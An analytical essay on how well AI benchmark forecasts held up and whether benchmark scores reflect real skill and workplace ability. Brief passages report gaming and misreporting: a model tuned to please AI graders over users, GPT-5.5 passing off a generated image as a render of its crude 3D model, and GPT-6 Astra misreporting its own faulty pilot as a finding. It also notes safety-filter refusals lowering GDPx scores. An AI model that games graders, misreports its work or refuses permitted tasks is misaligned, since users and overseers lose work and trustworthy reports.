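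Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell which part of a new method mattered. Steinhardt tried to explain the rise of about 18 points on MATH in the year to June 2023. Using his earlier estimates, he attributed about six points to a larger and better-trained model. He thought much of the rest came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions that had led to correct answers, although its developers had done this only to make the format easier to read. He had foreseen most sources of improvement but forgot that newer models would also be trained on more data.

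The effect of extra computing at test time is harder to isolate. Pimpale and colleagues left it out and warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result. Their forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low, but reasoning models combine a new kind of training with longer thinking, and nobody separated the effects of the two on these tests. The omission also can't explain the error on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

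The effect of the harness is much easier to see, because the same model can be tested in different harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% in the best public one. That 29-point difference is larger than any percentage-point error in the table for 2025. Rules about tools can also change a model's score. Soon after Steinhardt's 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. His question allowed no calculator, so the comparable record was 69.6%. If the question had allowed code, the forecast, which was about right, would have been some 15 points too low.

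Corrections to a benchmark also affect how a forecast compares with the results. Cotra forecast a score of 80% on FrontierMath, which may have been unreachable on the edition she was forecasting. Epoch AI later corrected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, so a perfect solver might have scored as little as 57% before the corrections, though some of the faults were presumably mild. The same forecast could have been impossibly high in May and too low in June, with little change in the models' abilities.

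Faulty tasks may also have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 16.4% of the tasks. Epoch AI cites estimates of 5% to 10% and doubts that faults explain why the record stopped near 81%, because at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks in its own tests. That 87% combines the successes of different models and may include tasks whose answers they had seen in training, so it doesn't show that a single model could have reached 87% without seeing the answers. Epoch AI leaves open whether the record fell short of 87% because models still couldn't reliably solve some tasks or just by chance.

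A few errors had more to do with people than with AI. Some survey respondents expected developers to withhold high scores on Cybench, since a model that wins hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. Others called the test hard without looking at how fast scores were rising. A few reasoned from the old SWE-bench Verified record of 55% because the survey's organisers took several weeks to update the figure to 71.7%. The outdated figure should have made the median forecast too low, but the median was still too high.

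### Fitted trends and expert judgement

The best evidence for forecasting by extending trends comes from the 2022 tournament. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no good evidence that even the median beat the rule. However, most of the questions were not about AI. They covered subjects such as the price of hydrogen and the use of nuclear weapons, and many involved slow changes or rare events, which the rule predicts well. The overall result doesn't show how the rule did on the AI questions.

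The curves and the survey did about equally well at forecasting results for the end of 2025. The curves were closer by one point on SWE-bench Verified and by four on Cybench. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench, but the curve there was for a simple harness, so the comparison wasn't fair. Pimpale and colleagues also published their curves a few weeks after the survey closed. Three benchmarks in one year are too few to show which approach is better, particularly as the same models set the records on more than one of them.

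The distinction between judgment and curve fitting is also blurry. Many of the survey's respondents extrapolated trends in their heads, and Cotra's forecast for the capability index did little more than add on last year's growth. Those who fit curves have to decide which models, dates and harnesses to include. Ignoring the trend altogether, as Barnett said he had done and as some respondents did with Cybench, does seem to make forecasts worse. Finnveden's old curves stayed about right on average for three years, which also suggests that the trend is worth using.

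Most of the forecasts tested here were made only a year ahead, whereas a forecast for 2030 covers four years. The longer-range forecasts date from 2021 and 2022, and nearly all of them predicted progress on language and reasoning that was too slow. That is not a good reason to move every date earlier, because these forecasts are not independent evidence. The competition, the bet and the tournament all included MATH and MMLU, and the forecasts in all three underestimated the same few models. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's wider set of AI questions had found weak signs of the opposite error, and by 2025 some forecasts were too slow and others too fast.

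Accuracy over a year is also weak evidence of who is right about when machines will outperform people at every task. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected this by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

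## Whether a high score reflects the skill being tested

So far, a forecast has counted as right if the published score was close to the predicted one. But a model can beat the human baseline on a reading test because it saw the answers during training, or because it picks the longest option and that option is usually correct. Such a score can still match the forecast, but by itself it doesn't show that AI reads or reasons better than people.

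### What a benchmark's name claims

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam written in difficult English has less construct validity for students who aren't fluent in English, because their marks partly reflect how well they read the language.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They warn that where construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", and they offer developers a checklist for improving their benchmarks. Margondai and colleagues, summarizing research on the subject, report that nearly all the benchmarks reviewed had weaknesses in how their developers defined the ability being tested or in how well the tasks represented it. A benchmark with these weaknesses may still measure the intended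 ability, but its developers have given readers little reason to believe it does.

Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing tests with each other. Two tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

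The second check is harder for AI, because newer models tend to do better on everything. If the scores of 30 models on two reasoning tests have a correlation of 0.8, but each test also has a correlation of 0.8 with a trivia quiz, the scores are no evidence that the tests measure reasoning in particular. This is a realistic worry, because Ho and colleagues could account for 81% of the variation in scores on the larger benchmarks with a single capability number per model.

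### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmark questions, their solutions and discussions of both. A model contaminated by this material can recall an answer it could not have worked out.

The usual check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. GSM1k did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Having people take both versions helps show whether the new one is harder. If a model falls from 90% to 80% while people fall from 85% to 82%, harder questions probably account for about three of the model's ten lost points, and contamination could explain the other seven.

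Liang and colleagues (2025), as Margondai and colleagues report, gave models only the description of a software fault and asked them to name the file that contained it. The models succeeded far more often on the projects from which SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, takes its tasks than on other projects. This suggests that they had memorised the faults, though they might instead have learned a lot about those projects in training without memorising the particular faults. Margondai and colleagues also cite an estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests had inflated success rates severalfold. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench similarly suggest that its scores overstate models' skill.

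Contamination can't explain success on questions written after the model was trained. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. It worked in ordinary language within the human time limit, and its gold-medal result was officially certified. This result is much better evidence of mathematical skill than a 99% score on MATH, whose problems have been public for years.

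### Shortcuts in the questions

Sometimes a test question contains a clue to its answer. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, which it does in half of them. The writers often added "not" to create a second sentence that doesn't follow, so the word appears in 60% of the second sentences that don't follow and only 10% of those that do. A program that ignores the first sentence and checks only whether the second contains "not" would correctly classify 300 of the pairs where the second doesn't follow and 450 of those where it does. It would score 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

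One check is to hide the first sentence and see whether the model still scores well above chance, which would mean it is using clues in the second. Another is to change a few words so that the correct answer changes, and see whether the model's answer changes with it. Margondai and colleagues cite work by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) on a related weakness, "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass a test on a concept and then fail to apply it.

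Test developers can also check a test by running a system that plainly lacks the skill. Before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games without instructions, it had programs play the games at random for up to a million steps. According to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although ARC Prize tolerates some lucky wins on the easy first levels.

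The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the benchmark, were meant to test how well a solver adapts to something new, but a program could solve some of them without adapting. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues later scored the same program at 17.0% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2, where they treat anything below 5% as noise.

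*ARC Prize 2025* describes a more recent case that is harder to dismiss as a trick. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-3 is 25,000 times as large. The work won the competition's first prize for papers, but the network had no general training. A score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 therefore can't by itself show that a system has general ability.

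### Training aimed at the format

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without seeing its questions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple method for grid puzzles. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most puzzles in the real test resemble ones the model has practised on.

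Keeping the test questions secret does little to prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both had secret sets, but ARC Prize believes developers' models over-fitted to them, learning the style of the test better than the skill behind it. This may partly explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from the few private test sets in their study.

ARC Prize's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the model grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. So its training data must have included ARC-AGI material. But that material could have been the public puzzles, which have been online since 2019, so this is far from proof that Google trained the model on millions of imitations. ARC Prize says it can't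 tell whether the over-fitting was deliberate or how much it raised scores.

Testing the same skill again in a less familiar form measures it better. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%. The Decoder compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other models, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

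Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. Opus 5 was developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so Anthropic could have trained on similar games. ARC Prize instead attributes the jump to better logical reasoning. Witness is one person's benchmark and can't be used to determine what data Anthropic used, so it supports at most the conclusion that some of the jump was specific to the format.

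Training can also optimize a model's answers for the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from late November 2026, thezvi judges OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is a reason to be careful with benchmarks graded by AI models.

### A favourable harness or many attempts

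Enough attempts can make up for having no skill at all. On the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game, a random player wins once in 355 tries. With 1,000 tries, it would win at least once with a probability of 94%. ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by scoring each level as

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the median person gets 1% for the level. If it needs twice as many, it gets 25%.

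A harness can raise scores by giving the model more chances to check its work, or by supplying ideas from the harness's builders. On ARC-AGI-2, a harness from the start-up Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

Running a harness on tasks its builders never saw shows whether it helps in general or has answers built in. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

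ARC Prize concludes that handcrafted strategies don't carry over to unseen games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise describes the first game as a known one. But neither game is among the three that the paper names as the researchers' targets, so the result might equally mean that the harness carries over to some new games but not others.

### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

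The ARC-AGI tests show most clearly that a high score can fail to carry over to a new test of a supposedly similar skill. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on the newly released ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026, a model had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best AI score was about 0.5%, although people had solved all 135 of its games.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | With its developer's context management |
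|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The squared formula makes low scores look worse than a simple count of solved games would, but it can't explain the sharp drop in March. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% therefore completed at most an eighth of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more.

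The 84.6% score on ARC-AGI-2 didn't carry over in March to ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that untrained people can finish. If the score had measured general reasoning, models should have done passably on these games. Over-fitting would explain this, but so would a real difference between the tests. ARC-AGI-2 shows the solver worked examples, whereas ARC-AGI-3 makes players explore, work out the goal and plan many moves ahead. A model could be good at finding rules in worked examples and still lack these other skills. In that case, the ARC-AGI-2 score was a sound measure of rule-finding, and the mistake was to treat it as a measure of general reasoning.

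The other conclusion, from September, is that within about half a year the models gained whatever they had lacked in March. In July, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued. Astra, using OpenAI's context management, saturated it on the day of its launch in September, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had remained unsaturated for about five years.

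How much Astra's result shows about its skill depends on which of its two scores is used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points above its best result on the standard harness.

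In July, OpenAI criticised the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every move because the harness discarded its reasoning and, eventually, its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

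François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepts this kind of help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter.

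That objection is a good reason to compare developers on the standard harness. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol there by 62.7% to 7.8%, and the widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. In an adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. The choice of harness also doesn't explain the low scores from March. If Opus 4.6 had tripled its result, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, it would still have reached only 1.5%.

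Going by OpenAI's estimate of human performance, even Astra's lower score, on the standard harness, probably beats the average human tester's. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones that Astra played. Alberto gives a much higher figure for people, over 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but its estimate fits ARC Prize's finding that only 42% of attempts at the public games ended in a complete solution.

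The two conclusions are compatible and bear on different versions of the forecast. If each new test delays AI by only a few months, resets like the one in March hardly threaten the forecast for a fixed list of tests by 2030. They do threaten the forecast for an open list, to which new tests can be added. That version is close to Chollet's own sign that AGI has arrived, which is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

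Existing models' scores on the day the next ARC-AGI edition appears would help distinguish real generalisation from fast catching-up. The models available when ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 appeared scored close to zero on them. If models as strong as Astra start the next edition at 40%, the skill has begun to carry over. If they start near zero again, Astra's 99.9% will look more like fast catching-up, as the 84.6% did in March.

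### When an inflated trend is still useful

In its 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI concedes that over-fitting makes it hard to compare models at one moment, but thinks it matters less for forecasts over several years. It argues that earlier benchmarks were over-fitted too, and models still gained related abilities as they solved them. If scores overstate progress, the projected dates will be too early, but the trend remains informative as long as some of the progress is real.

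ARC Prize's account of its own tests supports this, even though ARC Prize itself alleges over-fitting. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats the later gains on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of the same advance that made AI coding tools widely useful. Dismissing both gains as test preparation would have meant missing a real change.

Inflated scores do the least harm to a forecast when the inflation stays about the same size. Suppose people average 90% on a test, and the best published AI score is 70% and rises by ten points a year. On a straight-line trend, published scores will reach the human average in two years. If the same models always score five points lower on fresh questions, AI will take two and a half years to reach it, and an error of six months is tolerable in a forecast for 2030.

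Extrapolating from published scores works badly when the inflation grows. If the gap between old and fresh questions starts at five points and widens by five more each year, the score on fresh questions rises by only five points a year from 65%. It then takes five years to reach 90%, although the published scores are the same as before. There is still real progress, so Epoch AI's condition holds, but the forecast date is three years too early.

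Score inflation is most likely to grow once developers start targeting a benchmark. Two ARC-AGI-3 scores may reflect very different amounts of test preparation if one dates from before developers had seen the format and the other comes from a model they could have trained for it. A forecaster who fits a curve through both scores counts the effect of that difference as progress. The same error occurs when a developer switches to a better harness partway through the series of scores.

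Epoch AI's reply also concerns trends, but the claim that AI has surpassed people depends on the level of its scores. A model that scores 92% against a human baseline of 90% appears to have passed it. If five of those points come from contamination, the corrected score is 87%, which is below the baseline even if the trend is reliable. A model with a 20-point lead would still be ahead after the same correction.

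A forecaster can measure how much scores are inflated, and whether the inflation is growing, by fitting the trend to scores on fresh questions each year, with the same rules and test harness. Annual mathematics contests already supply such questions, along with new human scores.

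## What passing the tests shows about general ability and real work

Suppose AI beats people on every major benchmark, by a wide margin and on fresh questions. It would be natural to conclude that AI is now about as capable as people in general. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The benchmarks cover the abilities that matter.
- High scores go with wider competence in AI, as they do in people.
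- A system that does well on short tasks with complete instructions will also do well on long tasks with vague ones.

The benchmarks don't cover everything. Their developers favour abilities that they can score cheaply, and some important ones barely affect scores, such as judging whether an answer is likely to be right. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which language models reported 80% to 100% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Many benchmarks don't penalise this, because a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns zero. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost four points, to reflect the harm a wrong figure might do in a tax return, the same guess would lose 2.5 points on average.

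Most benchmarks also give models no chance to improve with practice, and models did poorly at this in Epoch AI's board-game test. People need much less material to learn from than models do. Margondai and colleagues report that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

### What correlated scores show

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. Test scores also predict job performance, though imperfectly, so an employer can learn something useful about an applicant from an hour of testing.

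AI models show a similar pattern, which is why Ho and colleagues' single number per model accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. This is probably the best argument for reading those scores as a sign of general ability. If developers had trained their models for each test separately, a model's score on one test would be little help in predicting its score on another.

Some evidence suggests that the gains also carry over to use at work. According to Newsroom America's summary of OpenAI's research, weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, and benchmark gains were linked to faster growth. However, OpenAI sells these models, and people can use a model more without giving it whole tasks.

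A correlation across models compares them only with each other, not with people. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on an exam and 10, 20 and 30 on an office project, which is a perfect correlation. If people average 70 on the exam and 90 on the project, the best model beats them by 10 points on the exam but trails them by 60 on the project. On this trend, even a model that scored 100 on the exam would score only 40 on the project.

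The human pattern differs because people acquire their abilities together. Someone who can answer doctoral chemistry questions has usually also spent years interpreting vague instructions, keeping track of unfinished work and noticing their own mistakes. An employer can mostly assume these other skills even though the exam doesn't test them, but a model can learn the chemistry without them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab encountered this difference when it had to remove eight tests to get a single scale that ranked human groups sensibly.

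The common factor therefore supports the prediction that the model with the highest scores will probably also be the best AI for most jobs. Finding out how that model compares with a person requires testing both on those jobs.

### Professional tasks with full instructions

In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy and asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which.

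Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. Since ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, it would score 55%.

OpenAI has since reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If those figures are right, AI has passed the professionals on this test. OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain alone doesn't show how either model compares with people.

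GDPval is a much better guide to office work than a multiple-choice exam, but it still resembles an exam in some ways. Patwardhan and colleagues put all the context in the prompt, allowed no questions or revisions, and found that models did worse when the prompt left context out. They excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so many of the comparisons must have been close or partly a matter of taste. A win rate also doesn't show whether a model that loses 17 comparisons in 100 produced slightly plainer documents in those cases or unusable ones.

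### Whole projects that a client would accept

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, set a stricter standard. They collected 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

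In October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. GDPval's 47.6% dates from about the same time, so the large difference must come mainly from the tasks and the standard. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier tests of AI agents concentrated on software, research and writing, which models were already fairly good at and which make up a much smaller share of real freelance work than of those tests.

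The rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain comes from better harnesses, which let each model work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs while a second AI agent criticised the results and sent them back for revision.

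Comparing AI's 15.8% with a human score of 100% would exaggerate AI's disadvantage. The human score is 100% only because every project in the index comes with a professional's successful work. Another freelancer given the same briefs would presumably fail some of the projects, and until somebody measures how many, the index has no proper human baseline.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. One of these projects shows how an AI judge could pass bad work. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have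 seen the problem, but an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software may check only the picture.

Both tests still leave out much of what an employee does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that need contact with people, physical work or a long wait before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that scores higher on such tests to be more useful. But they conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do the whole job.

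### Work with unclear goals

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular Epoch AI staff tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, where the instructions are less complete. They graded the results by the standards for employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

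These two results can be reconciled. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the work is acceptable only if it meets all of them. A model that meets each requirement 65% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90%. A model can therefore improve a lot while finishing almost no more tasks, and then start finishing most of them within a short period.

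Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A coding test might not catch this mistake, because the code ran as intended and Astra misinterpreted the result.

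In November 2026, Hong tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index, and still none met the standard for employees. Epoch AI had already removed the basic chart task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work.

In the same month, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of long assignments in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12%. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task about a fund that buys 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, roughly as a junior associate would. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

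GDPx is a deliberately hard test, and the 12% score would be more informative alongside a score for professionals working under the same limits, by default eight hours per task. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so part of the shortfall reflects refusals rather than inability. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) rated it poor at software engineering, one of the test's eleven fields.

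Research has the least clearly defined goals of all. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and the judges had their own answers in mind, but Epoch AI also saw sound engineering alongside unconvincing research.

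### Software developers with and without AI

AI's benchmark scores have risen fastest in software, so that should be the easiest place to see them carry over to work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

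The models in that trial, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggests that AI had begun to save time. Developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown of up to 9%. The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some therefore declined to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

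METR studied whether project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. The test scores therefore overstated how much of the work was ready to use. But the AI systems had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and a chance to revise, so the study doesn't show that the systems couldn't have fixed the rejected changes.

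### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a system has the same small chance of a fatal error at each step. The table shows how many steps it can take before its overall chance of success falls to a given level.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
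| 1 in 200 | 138 steps | 45 steps | 2 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |

In each row, the system can take about 69 times as many steps at 50% reliability as at 99%. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model of this kind. If a system completes 16-hour tasks half the time and its chance of failing stays constant, it can manage tasks of about five hours at 80% reliability and only 14 minutes at 99%. (80,000 Hours gives a figure of about three hours at 80% reliability, so the simple model's estimate is a little high.) An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can therefore rely on the system only for tasks much shorter than the headline figure of 16 hours.

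The same table helps explain why AI's task length has grown so quickly. A system that halves its error rate, either by making half as many mistakes or by catching half of them in time, doubles the length of the tasks it can complete at every level of reliability. But errors aren't always independent. In Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business that Margondai and colleagues describe, every model had some runs in which one mistake led to a series of others and the model never recovered.

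A system's average score can also hide how unreliable it is. AA-AnalystAgent is a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts. If the model got the other questions right four times out of five, its average score on a single attempt would be 92.5%. Someone who relies on the model every week would care more about the 62.5% figure.

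AI has narrowed the gap with human experts on long tasks since 2025, at least in software and AI research. Margondai and colleagues report an older comparison on RE-Bench in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had passed the human reference score on the five RE-Bench tasks it attempted.

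Length may not be the main obstacle in other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety found that on the Remote Labor Index, models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. A forecast that AI will soon handle month-long software tasks therefore doesn't imply that it will handle every shorter task.

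### Checking the work and answering for it

Someone has to decide whether AI's work is good enough, and checking takes time. If a task takes a person seven hours and checking AI's version takes one, the expected time with AI is

1 + (1 − p) × 7 hours

where p is the chance that AI's version is acceptable and the person otherwise starts again from scratch. At p = 50%, this comes to 4.5 hours. At 10% it is 7.3 hours, which is slower than not using AI at all. The break-even point is one in seven, or 14%.

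These numbers are close to those in GDPval, where the average task took seven hours and experts needed more than an hour to judge each comparison. On the same assumptions, an automation rate of 2.5% would waste a professional's time, while 15.8% would save a little. So AI can become worth trying long before it matches people, which partly explains how business use can grow while AI still fails most whole projects.

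The formula holds only if the person notices every bad result. When they miss one, the consequences come later and fall on whoever is responsible, such as the accountant who signed the return or the engineer who approved the bridge. Benchmark scores don't measure these consequences. AI's overconfidence makes this worse, because a person can't save time by checking only the low-confidence answers. Better models make fewer errors, but someone still has to be liable for those that remain, and higher scores don't determine who that is.

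Language and reasoning benchmarks don't test physical work, so AI could pass all of them and still be unable to install a kitchen. Margondai and colleagues cite a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks. Stanford HAI also finds that robots struggle in unstructured environments, with the exception of self-driving cars, which companies have deployed on a mass scale.

### Whether the gaps will close

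One reading of this evidence is that work is just a harder set of tests and AI is improving on it in the familiar way. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. A logistic curve through those two scores reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% in autumn 2027. Two points are too few for a reliable projection, and this one assumes that the gains from better harnesses will continue. Still, even if it is two years too early, AI would complete most of the projects before 2030. Epoch AI's chart task also shows how AI can progress from producing work that needs fixing to producing work that people use without changes.

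The opposing reading is that every test of work, including the harder ones, leaves out what makes work hard. Mazeika and colleagues had to remove human contact and delayed results from their projects to make them gradable. AI could reach 90% on these projects and still be poor at dealing with a client who changes their mind or at choosing which project to do. On new tests that restore some of the difficulty, such as GDPx and Epoch AI's staff tasks, models that beat experts on older tests have so far scored low or produced work that needs revision.

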